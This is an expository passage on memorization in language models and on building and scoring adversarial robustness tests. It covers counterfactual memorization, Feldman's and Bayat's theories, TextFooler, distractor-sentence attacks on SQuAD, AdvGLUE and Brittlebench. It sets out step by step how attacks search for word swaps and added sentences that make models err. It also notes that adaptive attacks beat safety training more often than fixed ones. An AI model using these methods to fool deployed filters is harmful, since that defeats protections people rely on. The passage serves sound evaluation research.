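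Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three text collections, giving every model a random quarter of about two million documents. Any given document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300, so the same 400 models could be used to test every document. They scored each model by the share of tokens it predicted correctly. Comparing just two models, one trained with a document and one without it, would be useless in practice because the chance differences between training runs are far larger than the effect of a single document.

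In a collection of news articles, the most memorized texts were unusual. A press release in capital letters had a memorization score of 0.65, and a recipe scored 0.58. A report about a suspended student scored 0.28, and automatically generated stock option notices scored about 0.04.

The notices scored low because the collection contained many near copies of them, and such copies are the main reason the measure misleads. If the data contains k near copies of the earlier question with scores of 0.9 and 0.3, each as good as the original, a model trained on a random quarter of the data without the original misses all the copies with probability 0.75^k. The measured value is then 0.6 × 0.75^k, which is 0.45 for one copy and 0.03 for ten. Popular benchmark questions are on many websites, so counterfactual memorization can be close to zero for the items a model recites best. Removing an item together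 with all its near copies would correct this, if the tester can find them.

The difference can also be small because both scores are low. Models that score 0.1 on an item when trained on it and 0.05 when not have the same difference as models that score 0.9 and 0.85. Zhang and colleagues found low memorization for the hardest texts, often badly formatted or in foreign languages, because even the models trained on them predicted them badly. Reporting both scores along with the difference helps readers distinguish these cases.

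The method needs the full training data and enough computing power to train hundreds of models, which rules it out for large models. Zhang and colleagues trained models of about 112 million parameters for 60 passes over the data, far more than developers usually make with large corpora. Memorization grew with the number of passes, so their values do not carry over to other models. The result also describes a training procedure on average, so it is weak evidence about any one finished model.

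Comparing the same 400 models also shows whether memorizing one text helps with another. Counterfactual influence is the change in the score on one text, x′, when a different text, x, is added to the training data. It was 0.38 for a training article and a validation article with identical text, 0.12 for two nearly identical reports about a book by Pope Benedict XVI, 0.07 for two accounts of an ice hockey game with slightly different wording, and 0.04 for two reports of a turkey recall, one much more detailed than the other. The benefit shrank quickly as the wording diverged. Zhang and colleagues suspect that more capable models would benefit more from a memorized text that shares the new text's meaning but few of its words.

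### Feldman's argument that rare examples must be memorized

Feldman argues that for many kinds of data the most accurate model has to memorize. Statisticians traditionally treated memorization as a fault because they expected a model that fits every random detail of its training data to do worse on new data.

A sentiment classifier's training set of 10,000 app reviews might include one that praises a white-noise app because it "put me to sleep in minutes", which would be a complaint about almost any other app. The classifier can fit this review only by treating it as an exception. Whether that improves its later predictions depends on how common such reviews are. The exception will help with a small but real part of future reviews if about one in 10,000 is like this, but it will almost never matter if only one in ten million is. The training data contains exactly one such review in either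 case, so the learning algorithm cannot determine how common they are.

Feldman models data as a mixture of many subpopulations, each with its own label and an unknown frequency. Ignoring a single useless exception costs nothing, and ignoring a useful one costs about 1/n in accuracy, where n is the number of training examples. If many subpopulations have a frequency near 1/n, the useful exceptions add up, and the best policy is to fit all the one-off examples. In the basic version, where all labels are correct, the theorem implies

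error ≥ lowest possible error + τ · (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong)

τ = E[α² (1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α (1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation, and τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once.

Feldman works this out for n = 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and each of these that the model gets wrong adds about 0.47/n to its expected error rate. With ten equally common classes, a model that guesses on these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible rate of about 15%. If no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n, getting such examples wrong adds very little error, however many there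 are.

The argument assumes that what a model learns from one member of a subpopulation carries over to the others, and that most labels are right. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorizing wrong labels can lower accuracy when there are many of them.

Most of the empirical support comes from image classifiers. Differentially private training limits how much a model can depend on any single example. Feldman cites a study in which it lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, and from 99.2% to 98% on the more uniform handwritten digits of MNIST. Private training also adds noise, so reduced memorization may not explain all of the loss. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later removed memorized examples from several image datasets, and accuracy fell significantly. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in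 NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first test of the theory on language tasks, and the survey counts its results as support.

### What the argument implies under shift

Feldman draws the training and test data from the same distribution. A review is worth memorizing if reviews from its subpopulation are frequent enough in the test data, and its appearance in the training data is evidence of that only because the two distributions are identical. Under covariate shift, the value of a memorized exception depends on its subpopulation's share of the new test data, regardless of its share of the training data.

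Memorizing the review of the white-noise app would help more than before in a test on sleep and meditation apps. It would have no effect in a test on mascara reviews, which are unlikely to mention falling asleep, and it could hurt in a test on reviews of novels, because a classifier that had learned to read "put me to sleep" as praise would misclassify reviews by bored readers. Feldman's theorem thus supports memorization on an out-of-distribution test only to the extent that rare training cases recur there with the same answer.

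Memorization can also help on test inputs that combine rare features never seen together in training. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) extended the theory to such inputs in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*. For a linear model, they proved that the error on an input combining t features, each seen once, stays around σ²t, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the training labels. With clean labels, the model can combine almost all the rare features correctly.

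Zhou and colleagues also trained small image networks to add three numbers, each shown as a picture. Ten of the pictures were unfamiliar characters that appeared exactly once in the training data, and every test input contained two of them. A network that processed each picture separately and added the results had a test loss of 0.18. When strong weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, prevented memorization, the loss rose to 2.87. A network that mixed the pictures from its first layer onwards had a loss of about 23 with or without weight decay, even though it also memorized the training data without weight decay.

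Memorized parts can therefore help with new combinations if the model keeps the parts separate. It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Weight decay affects more than memorization, so it may have harmed the first network in other ways.

### Bayat's argument that memorization can hide a shortcut

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) describes a situation in which memorizing exceptions makes a model worse under shift. Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels, and 90% of the training photographs show cows on grass or camels on sand. The background is a shortcut, a dataset bias that the model can exploit. In the test data, both animals appear equally often on both backgrounds. This is a covariate shift, because a cow on sand is still labelled a cow.

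Formally, the label y and the background a are each +1 or −1, and the input has three parts:

x = (x_y, γ·x_a, ε)

- x_y is the core feature, the animal itself. It varies around y.
- x_a is the shortcut, which varies around a. In the training data a equals y with probability 0.9, and in the test data with probability 0.5. The factor γ, set to 5, makes the shortcut easier to learn than the core feature.
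- ε is a long list of random details that differ from one photograph to the next and have nothing to do with the label.

Without ε, the model first learns the shortcut, which gets the majority right. The remaining errors on cows on sand and camels on grass then push it toward the core feature, the animal. With ε, the model can fit these exceptions through their irrelevant details, such as an oddly shaped cloud. The training loss then falls to zero, so no errors remain to push the model toward the core feature.

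Bayat and colleagues proved this for a linear model with very weak regularization and a growing training set, provided that there are enough irrelevant details and the shortcut is strong enough. The model classifies every training example correctly, but the probability that its prediction on a new example matches the background approaches 1. Its accuracy is then about 90% on new photographs from the training distribution, so a random split would not reveal the problem. On the shifted test, its accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing.

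The two theories agree that models memorize exceptions but differ on what the model retains. In Feldman's, it retains something that applies to other members of the same subpopulation. In Bayat's, it retains an incidental detail of one photograph, and the exceptions were the only training examples that could have corrected the shortcut. Memorization should therefore do the most harm under distribution shift when the training data contains a shortcut that fails on the test data and a better rule was available. Without a shortcut, it may do no harm. Bayat and colleagues also trained models on numerical data with noisy labels. When the irrelevant details were weak, the model memorized the noise but still followed the true curve on new inputs. When the details were ten times stronger, it learned the curve only partly.

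### Training against memorized exceptions

Their remedy, memorization-aware training (MAT), uses predictions from a model that has not trained on the example in question. They train two auxiliary networks on random halves of the data, so that every example has a held-out prediction, and then train the main model f with the loss

L = (1/n) Σ ℓ(softmax(f(xᵢ) + log p̄(· | xᵢ)), yᵢ)

where ℓ is the usual cross-entropy loss and p̄ is the held-out prediction, corrected for how often the auxiliary networks confuse the classes. For a cow on grass, the held-out prediction might give "cow" a probability of 0.95. Before f has learned anything, the loss is −log 0.95, or 0.05, so there is little left to gain from the background. For a cow on sand, the held-out probability might be 0.05. The loss then starts at 3.0, and f has to find a feature strong enough to overcome the misleading background.

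Bayat and colleagues tested MAT on four datasets with known shortcuts, two of images and two of text. A model's worst group is the combination of label and shortcut on which it is least accurate, such as waterbirds photographed on land. The table gives accuracies for the version in which the researchers knew the groups in the validation data but not in the training data.

| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, MAT | Average, ordinary training | Average, MAT |
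|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (images) | 72.6% | 88.1% | 97.3% | 90.4% |
| CelebA (images) | 47.2% | 90.5% | 95.6% | 92.4% |
| MultiNLI (inference between sentences) | 67.9% | 74.6% | 82.4% | 79.4% |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 69.5% | 74.0% | 83.1% | 84.3% |

MAT improved worst-group accuracy on all four datasets, though much less on text than on images. It also slightly outperformed GroupDRO on each, an established method that also needs to know the groups in the training data. Average accuracy fell on three of the four datasets, as one would expect if the shortcut had been raising accuracy there. Two other methods did better than MAT on the worst group of Waterbirds, reaching over 90%. Without any group labels, MAT raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments by only 0.9 points.

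These gains do not prove that memorization caused the poor results, because MAT also gives more weight to difficult examples, which could help by itself. Estimated memorization scores on Waterbirds provide more direct evidence. After ordinary training, the scores were higher for birds on the unusual background than for the rest. After MAT, they were lower overall and similar across groups.

### Raising memorization pressure in otherwise identical models

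Both theories concern classifiers, and comparing existing language models cannot test them well, because models that memorize more usually differ in size and training data too. Zhang and Emami therefore trained families of models that differ in a single parameter, α, which sets how hard the training pushes toward confident predictions:

L = (1 − α) · L_standard + α · L_sharp

L_standard is the usual loss, −Σ log softmax(z), evaluated at the correct tokens, where z is the model's raw scores for all possible next tokens. L_sharp is the same loss with z divided by a temperature τ. The main experiments use τ = 0.1, which makes every difference between scores ten times larger. With only two possible tokens, if the correct one scores one point lower than the other, the standard loss is 1.3 and the sharp loss is 10. If it scores one point higher, the standard loss is 0.3 and the sharp loss is about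 0.00005.

Zhang and Emami attribute the effect of α to the sharp loss reinforcing predictions that are already fairly confident. But the example suggests that the sharp loss mainly penalizes cases where the correct token is behind or barely ahead of the alternatives, and adds almost nothing once it has a clear lead. Either way, a higher α makes the model fit its training text more closely. At α = 0, training is ordinary and the model memorizes as much as it normally would.

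The six models were DistilGPT2, GPT-2 Small, TinyLLaMA and three OPT models, with a reported 82 million to 27 billion parameters. Zhang and Emami put 50 questions with their answers from each of five multiple-choice benchmarks into the training data and held back another 950 from each. They then trained each model at six values of α from 0 to 1, repeating the included questions during training.

Accuracy on the seen questions rose with α in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The slopes ranged from 0.03 to 0.38, or roughly 3 to 38 percentage points over the full range of α. The average slope was 0.10 for the smallest model and 0.21 for the largest. Accuracy on the unseen questions changed by at most 0.7 points between α = 0 and α = 1.

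So heavier memorization of some questions neither helped nor harmed the models on other questions of the same kind. This fits both theories. Feldman's argument predicts little benefit, because fifty questions are unlikely to cover many of the rare subpopulations in the other 950. Bayat's argument for harm requires the memorized questions to be exceptions to a shortcut, and there is no reason to think they were, since Zhang and Emami picked them at random.

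The experiment does not show how memorization affects accuracy under distribution shift, because the unseen questions come from the same benchmarks as the seen ones. Zhang and Emami tested robustness once, by perturbing the inputs of SWAG, a benchmark that asks how a described scene continues, and they call the results inconclusive. Accuracy there was around 30%, and guessing among the four answers would give 25%, so there was little room for it to fall. A better test would give the whole family of models questions from another source, or versions of the seen questions altered so that the remembered answer is wrong.

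Some of the reported numbers are also hard to reconcile. GPT-2 Small's accuracy on unseen ARC-Easy questions at α = 0 is 45.8% in one table and 63.2% in another. The gap in loss between unseen and seen items widens from 0.17 to 0.82 as α rises, as expected if the model memorizes the seen ones. But on SWAG, the corresponding gap in perplexity shrinks from 5.7 to 0.6, which Zhang and Emami also count as a sign of memorization. The rise on seen questions is consistent enough to be credible despite these problems, but the exact sizes are less certain.

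The one benefit beyond the seen questions was on TruthfulQA, whose open-ended questions often invite a popular misconception. The share of GPT-2 Small's answers that were truthful rose from 32.4% to 41.7% as α went from 0 to 0.6. Zhang and Emami attribute this to better recall of facts from the training data. If they are right, the effect of memorization depends on whether a task calls for stored facts.

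### Why factual questions, translation and arithmetic differ

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared tasks in this respect. They used the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and a public training corpus, the Pile. No test set shared a run of 8 or 14 words with this corpus, so by that standard the models had not seen the questions. What Wang and colleagues wanted to know was whether the models' answers followed the frequencies of related phrases in the corpus. They call this distributional memorization and measure it as follows:

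1. Take phrases of n words from each test input and its correct output, and keep the pairs that an embedding model rates as close in meaning. For the question "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" a pair could be "Middlemarch" and "George Eliot".
2. Count how often the two phrases occur in the same training document, and divide by how often the input phrase occurs at all. This estimates how strongly the corpus associates the output with the input.
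3. Compute the probability that the language model gives to the output phrase when it answers the question.
4. Rank all pairs by the corpus estimate and by the model's probability, and compute the Spearman correlation between the rankings. It is 1 if they agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

The correlation was highest on TriviaQA, a set of factual quiz questions, where it exceeded 0.35 and rose with model size. It exceeded 0.25 on the knowledge questions in MMLU but fell as models grew. It was not statistically significant for translation between European languages or for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems.

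The nature of the tasks plausibly explains this. Nothing about *Middlemarch* implies its author's name, so a model can only learn the link from texts that mention both, and more such texts strengthen it. In arithmetic, the right answer depends on the numbers in the problem, not on how often "42" occurs near "apples". Translation is in between, because a model learns word pairs from texts in which they occur together, but the right translation depends on the sentence. Translation improved with the number of related phrase pairs in the corpus, though the models' choices did not follow the pairs' frequencies. Larger models also produced more phrase pairs that never occur together in the corpus, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign of generalization.

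The arithmetic result is weak evidence because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems, too few to show how a competent model solves them. Wang and colleagues also define generalization as the opposite of distributional memorization, so a model that guessed at random would count as generalizing. Distributional memorization is also broader than memorization as defined here, since the correlation does not depend on any particular document. A model that had learned a fact from 500 sources would score high on it, though many people would call that knowledge.

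Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite each task's instruction in two ways, one more similar to the training corpus and one less similar. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model answered 28.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly with the more familiar instruction and 23.2% with the less familiar one. An instruction-tuned version of OLMo, another open model, scored 29% and 10%. On arithmetic, every model did better with the less familiar instruction, but by at most 1.6 points. Because each task had only one rewritten instruction of each kind, some of these differences may come from the particular wording.

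Unfamiliar input may reduce a model's reliance on memorized text. An earlier study by Merrill and colleagues found that larger models produce fewer new phrases, the opposite of the translation result. Wang and colleagues point out that the earlier study took its prompts from held-out parts of the Pile, while the translation data comes from outside it. They suggest that in-distribution prompts make a model rely more on memorized text.

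For factual questions, the correlation with frequency suggests that memorization will mislead when the answer changed shortly before a model's knowledge cutoff. For example, if a country has just changed its prime minister, most of the training documents that mention the office still name the predecessor. A model whose answers follow frequency would tend to give the old name, even though the new one is in its training data.

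## Building and scoring adversarial tests

A model that depends on the exact wording of its training data should fail when the wording changes but the right answer stays the same. To find such failures, adversarial testers take an item the model answers correctly and edit it until the model errs or the permitted edits run out. The next section covers edits that change the right answer, which need a different kind of test.

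### The search problem

Let x be an input, y its right answer and f the model. A(x) is the set of permitted versions of x, including x itself, and y must be the right answer to all of them. The attacker's problem is to

find x′ in A(x) such that f(x′) ≠ y

The model is robust on this item only if no such x′ exists, and its robust accuracy is the share of test items on which it is robust. Nobody can try every version of a long text, so a search that finds no x′ doesn't prove that the model is robust. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and a better search may lower that bound.

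The result also depends on what A(x) permits. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) requires the new input to be close to the old one, and the tester decides what counts as close.

### Replacing words

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, described TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms. It works as follows:

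1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the model's confidence in the right answer falls. If the deletion already changes the model's answer, add the rise in confidence in the new answer. The total is the word's importance.
2. Sort the words by importance, leaving out function words such as "the" and "when".
3. For the most important word, collect up to 50 words of similar meaning, and discard those that are a different part of speech.
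4. Try each remaining candidate in the sentence. Discard it if an embedding model rates the new sentence as too unlike the old one.
5. If any candidate makes the model err, stop and keep the one that leaves the sentence closest to the original. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most, and go on to the next word.

One film review reads "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The TextFooler attack changed a small neural network's classification of this review by replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". On Yelp reviews, the attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 97.0% to 6.6%. On average, it changed 13.9% of the words in a review and queried the model 827 times.

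Most of the damage comes from choosing which words to replace. Jin and colleagues also replaced randomly chosen words at the same rate, still picking the most harmful synonym for each. BERT then scored 68.3% on short film reviews, compared with 86.0% on the originals and 11.5% under the full attack.

### Misspelling, paraphrasing and distracting

A character attack finds the important words in the same way and misspells them, such as by turning "foolish" into "fo01ish". Most people can easily read the misspelled words, so these edits rarely change the meaning. Paraphrase attacks rewrite the whole sentence, often to fit a different grammatical pattern. Preserving the meaning is harder with these attacks because, as Jia and Liang point out, most edits to a sentence change its meaning.

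Jia and Liang tested models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, by adding a sentence to each paragraph and leaving the rest unchanged. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", their program first changed the details to get "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" It then combined this question with a made-up answer of the right type, "Central Park", to form the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowd workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the right answer. The program tried up to five approved sentences at the end of the paragraph and kept the one that lowered the model's score most.

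The average F1 score of sixteen reading systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when a sentence was added to each passage. F1 measures the word overlap between the given answer and the right one. In a closer analysis of four systems, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence.

The added sentence exposes a different weakness from the synonyms. A model fooled by TextFooler reacts to a change that makes no difference, whereas a model that answers "Central Park" fails to react to changes that matter, such as NBC for ABC.

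### Checking that the meaning survived

Automatic attacks often change a text so much that its original label y is no longer correct. Jin and colleagues had people label original and altered texts, and the labels agreed for 92% of film reviews but only 85% of items from SNLI, the inference dataset. In one inference item, the premise is about a kid running. If the second sentence is changed from "a kid is running" to "a girl is running", it no longer follows from the premise, so a model is right to change its answer.

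Invalid edits are probably more common among successful attacks than among edits in general, because a competent model changes its answer when the meaning changes. If a model never made a mistake, every successful attack on it would be invalid, so human checks matter more as models improve.

The largest set of such checks comes from AdvGLUE, which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built from five tasks in GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. They ran 14 kinds of attack against BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models, and filtered the output of the automatic ones:

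- An example had to fool all three targets.
- Word-level attacks could change at most 15% of the words.
- Five people labelled each remaining example. At least four had to agree, and their label had to match the original one.

About 90% of the generated examples failed. The paper's abstract attributes this to changed meanings and confused readers, but in the paper's own breakdown, the automatic stage removed some 60 to 80% of examples because they fooled only some of the target models or changed too many words. More than half of the examples that reached human readers were also unusable, roughly 30 to 40% because the readers disagreed and 20 to 30% because the label had changed.

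When an attack is scored on the worst of several tries, it gets credit for mistakes people would have made anyway. In Jia and Liang's study, human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 when they counted the worst of up to five versions, but only to 89.2 with one randomly chosen sentence. Language models that sample their answers also make such chance mistakes. Asking the model the unaltered question as many times as the attack queries it shows how many answers would have changed without the attack.

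### From flipped items to a score

Suppose a test has 1,000 items, the model answers 900 correctly, and an attack flips 270 of those.

attack success rate = 270 / 900 = 30%

robust accuracy = (900 − 270) / 1,000 = 63%

Reviewers then read the 270 altered items and find that 54 have changed their meaning. Without those 54, the figures are

attack success rate = 216 / 846 = 25.5%

robust accuracy = 630 / 946 = 66.6%

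The 54 items are also excluded from the denominators, because nobody knows whether the model would have withstood a valid edit of them. Wang and colleagues keep all the initially correct items in the denominator when they recompute the success rate after filtering. Here that would give 216/900, or 24%, and in effect count every rejected edit as a failed attack. A more careful tester would resume the search on those 54 items, since it stopped at an invalid edit and might still find a valid one. Reviewers should also read a sample of the items that did not flip, because if an edit changed an item's meaning, the model's unchanged answer is wrong.

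Robust accuracy and attack success rate both need to be read alongside accuracy on the unaltered items. If a second model gets 700 answers right and the attack flips 70 of them, its robust accuracy is also 63%, but its attack success rate is 10%. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) uses the difference between accuracy before and after the attack, which is 27 points for the first model and 7 for the second. On a ready-made test set, this difference can hide some flips, because edits that turn wrong answers into right ones offset edits that turn right answers into wrong ones.

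Deniz and colleagues report that one base model's adversarial score fell from 56.9 to 2.6 after it was trained to imitate the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and they attribute the drop to brittle decision boundaries. But the tasks have two or three possible answers, so guessing would score between 33 and 50. A score of 2.6 could mean that the model no longer gave its answers in the required form. Its accuracy on the original, unaltered GLUE items would help to settle this, but the paper does not report it.

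### Access to the model, and fixed or fitted attacks

Attackers differ in what they can see. Those with access to a model's gradients can calculate which words matter instead of deleting words one by one. TextFooler needs only the model's confidence scores, and other attacks need only its answers. The usual names for these levels of access are white-box and black-box, but usage varies. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, count access to a model's raw output scores as white-box, while Jin and colleagues call TextFooler black-box even though it uses confidence scores. A report should include what the attacker saw and how many queries the attack made.

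Attacks are stronger when the attacker has more access to the model. In Jia and Liang's study, four reading systems had an average F1 of about 76 on the original paragraphs. The average fell to 43 when a random approved sentence was added, which requires no access to the systems, and to 31 when the attacker used the worst of up to five such sentences. It fell to 7 when the attacker could read the systems' probabilities and search for any ten words to add. Those ten words could be gibberish, so access accounts for only part of the difference.

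A tester can run a new search against every model or give every model the same altered items. A fixed set takes less work and lets the tester compare models on the same items, but it overstates robustness because edits fitted to one model often fail against another. BERT correctly classified about 90% of the long film reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool a simpler network, almost the same as its 90.9% on unaltered reviews. When TextFooler altered the reviews to fool BERT itself, accuracy was 13.6%. Similarly, in Jia and Liang's tests, one system scored 2.7 on gibberish fitted to it and between 46 and 61 on gibberish fitted to the other three systems. Their grammatical sentences transferred much better, probably because they exploit a weakness that all four systems shared.

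Fixed adversarial test sets also become less effective once developers train on them. Jia and Liang retrained a system on paragraphs with added sentences, and its score on the adversarial test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the added sentence from the end of the paragraph to the beginning and changed the made-up answers, the score fell to 39.2. The system had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to avoid answering with a few particular names.

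The same gap appears in tests of safety training. Deniz and colleagues found that most of the commercial models they tested withstood fixed attacks much better than attacks that adapt to the model.

### AdvGLUE and recent models

AdvGLUE is a fixed set, but it is harder than most because every automatically generated example had to fool three target models. ELECTRA, which was not used to build the set, scored 93.2 on GLUE and 41.7 on AdvGLUE. DeBERTa, the best model at the time, scored 60.9 on AdvGLUE. These scores are not robust accuracies in the sense defined above, because the set leaves out the items on which the attacks failed.

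Deniz and colleagues tested recent models on AdvGLUE and on a later set, AdvGLUE++, which also contains examples from TextFooler and similar attacks. The averages below cover the five tasks. RTE is the inference task with two possible answers.

| Model | AdvGLUE, average | AdvGLUE++, average | AdvGLUE, RTE only | AdvGLUE++, RTE only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 85.4 | 68.9 | 90.1 | 52.8 |
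| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3 | 67.1 | 87.7 | 57.7 |
| Grok 4 | 80.2 | 60.5 | 96.3 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5 | 79.2 | 64.0 | 90.1 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 77.9 | 61.7 | 84.0 | 43.6 |
| Claude 4.5 | 72.1 | 51.1 | 88.9 | 45.7 |

All six are well above the best AdvGLUE score from 2021. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The paper's scores on AdvGLUE's RTE items are all multiples of 1/81, but the benchmark's hidden test set has 304 such items. Deniz and colleagues therefore seem to have used the small part of the benchmark that has been public since 2021. If so, each RTE item is worth more than a percentage point, and the models may have trained on the public items.

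The AdvGLUE++ results are a doubtful measure of robustness. Models that answer around 90% of the RTE items in AdvGLUE correctly score near chance on those in AdvGLUE++. On a three-answer inference task in the same set, Claude 4.5 scored 27.6, less than it would get by guessing. Either attacks prepared in advance work extremely well on models of this quality, or the answer key is now wrong for many of the altered items. The "kid" and "girl" example makes the second explanation more likely, at least for inference. To find out, the tester would need people to relabel a sample of the items.

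### Worst-case and average-case tests

TextFooler is a worst-case test because it counts an item as a failure if the search finds even one version that fools the model. An average-case test changes items without using the model and measures accuracy on the changed items. The worst case matters when someone gains from the model's errors, as spammers do when a filter fails. The average case is more relevant to ordinary users who mistype. The two can give very different results. BERT's accuracy was 68.3% with random word choice and 11.5% with a search.

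Some papers call a test "adversarial" even though it doesn't search for inputs that make the tested model fail. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) uses the term for an evaluation in which BERT generated substitute words for exam questions. The procedure didn't use the outputs of the Gemini models being tested to choose the words, so it measures average-case performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash did relatively well on the multiple-choice questions, but this doesn't show how it would do if the substitutions were chosen to make it fail.

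### Whether accuracy already predicts robustness

If models became robust on a task simply by getting good at it, separate robustness tests would matter less. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue for roughly this. They gave nine open-weight models 100 questions from each of six datasets, from film reviews (IMDB) to graduate-level science (GPQA). Each question appeared in 24 forms, which combined

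- two wordings of the prompt,
- two or four worked examples,
- no noise, spaces replaced by another character such as a tab, or a random string of 70 characters at the start and end,
- two temperatures, which set how random the model's choice of words is.

A model is consistent on a question if all 24 of its answers are the same, whether right or wrong. Across models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency. On IMDB, the models were 95 to 97% accurate and were consistent on 81 to 94% of the reviews.

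Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare this with a chance baseline. If a model independently has a 96% chance of being right each time, the chance of 24 right answers in a row is 0.96²⁴, or about 0.38. For the IMDB models the baseline is between 33 and 54%, so they are far more consistent than chance. But the baseline is easy to beat, because models tend to miss the same difficult items every time. A model that always gave the same wrong answers to the same 4% of reviews would be 100% consistent.

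The relationship between accuracy and consistency also has exceptions. The models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of them and the smaller one on 56%. Some of the inconsistency may be due to temperature rather than wording. In a separate benchmark of questions about tables, which the paper cites in support, Llama 3.1 8B has the highest robustness on one dataset of financial questions, with an accuracy of 4%. The benchmark rates models as more robust when their scores vary less, and the scores of a model that is nearly always wrong can't vary much.

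Ashury-Tahan and colleagues state that they did not test strong adversarial attacks or closed models. The first omission matters more, because high accuracy did not protect models of BERT's generation from such attacks. BERT was 97% accurate on Yelp reviews, yet an adversarial search made it misclassify almost all of them. It is still unknown whether high accuracy protects current models, and this experiment cannot show whether it does.

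*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that the chatbots it tested correctly answered over 90% of well-formed questions about recent news. On variants that contained errors, with six options to choose from, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%. An error in a question may change the correct response, so these scores don't purely measure robustness to harmless edits.

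*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Ashury-Tahan and colleagues. Romanou's team applied harmless edits to public benchmarks and tested eight models, including two commercial ones. The table shows how many points five of the models lost to the worst edit in each group, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning.

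| Model | Typos and other word-level edits | Padding with spaces, quotation marks or new lines | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos hurt every model, while paraphrases hurt almost none except GPT-5. By default, each word has a 50% chance of getting a typo. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that its standardized language may have made some questions easier. Applying two kinds of edit to the same question lowered Qwen3 8B's performance on MMLU by as much as 45%. On the three most harmful word-level edits, letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step only reduced its average loss from 2.8 points to 2.4.

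The edits nearly always preserved the meaning. A language model checked 2,400 items with the riskiest edits and found five in which the edit had destroyed something essential, for instance by splitting the phrase "greater than". Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with the model in 94% of cases.

For anyone comparing models, the most awkward result is that a single kind of edit changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Romanou and colleagues also divide the variance in a model's results into two parts:

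Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question

Y, the score for an answer, is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model always gets 60 of 100 questions right, always gets 20 wrong, and gets the other 20 right in half of their versions. The total variance is 0.21, of which 0.05 comes from differences between versions of the last 20 questions, so wording accounts for 24% of the variance. The measured share was around half for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. Each model answered each version only once, so these shares include any randomness in the answers and are upper bounds on the effect of wording.

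The share was over half on GPQA and MMLU. Romanou and colleagues interpret this as saturation, meaning that models have become so similar in knowledge that wording makes the remaining difference. That seems doubtful for GPQA, on which the open models in Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' study averaged 45%. When a model assigns similar probabilities to several answers, small changes to the question can easily change its choice. This would produce the same result and fit the link between accuracy and consistency.

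The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare tasks that range from very easy to very hard, and accuracy predicts consistency well across that range. Someone choosing a model usually compares several on one task, where their accuracies are close together. The difference between the two gpt-oss models and the unstable rankings in *Brittlebench* are better guides for that comparison, and a separate robustness test is still worth running.

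### How memorization affects the scores

Memorizing a question can help a model answer the original but not the altered version. The model in the worked example had 900 correct answers, 270 flips and a robust accuracy of 63%. Suppose it also trained on 50 of the questions it used to get wrong and now answers them by recognizing the exact wording. If the attack flips all 50, there are 950 correct answers and 320 flips. The attack success rate rises from 30% to 33.7%, while robust accuracy stays at 63%. The higher success rate makes the model look more fragile, although it does as well as before on the altered items.

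If the model has memorized the answers in a form that survives the edits, there are 950 correct answers and still 270 flips, so the attack success rate falls to 28.4% and robust accuracy rises to 68%. This is often the case for well-known facts, because a model trained on hundreds of wordings of a fact is unlikely to depend on any particular one. Contamination can therefore raise or lower an attack success rate, and testers should separately score any items they know are contaminated.

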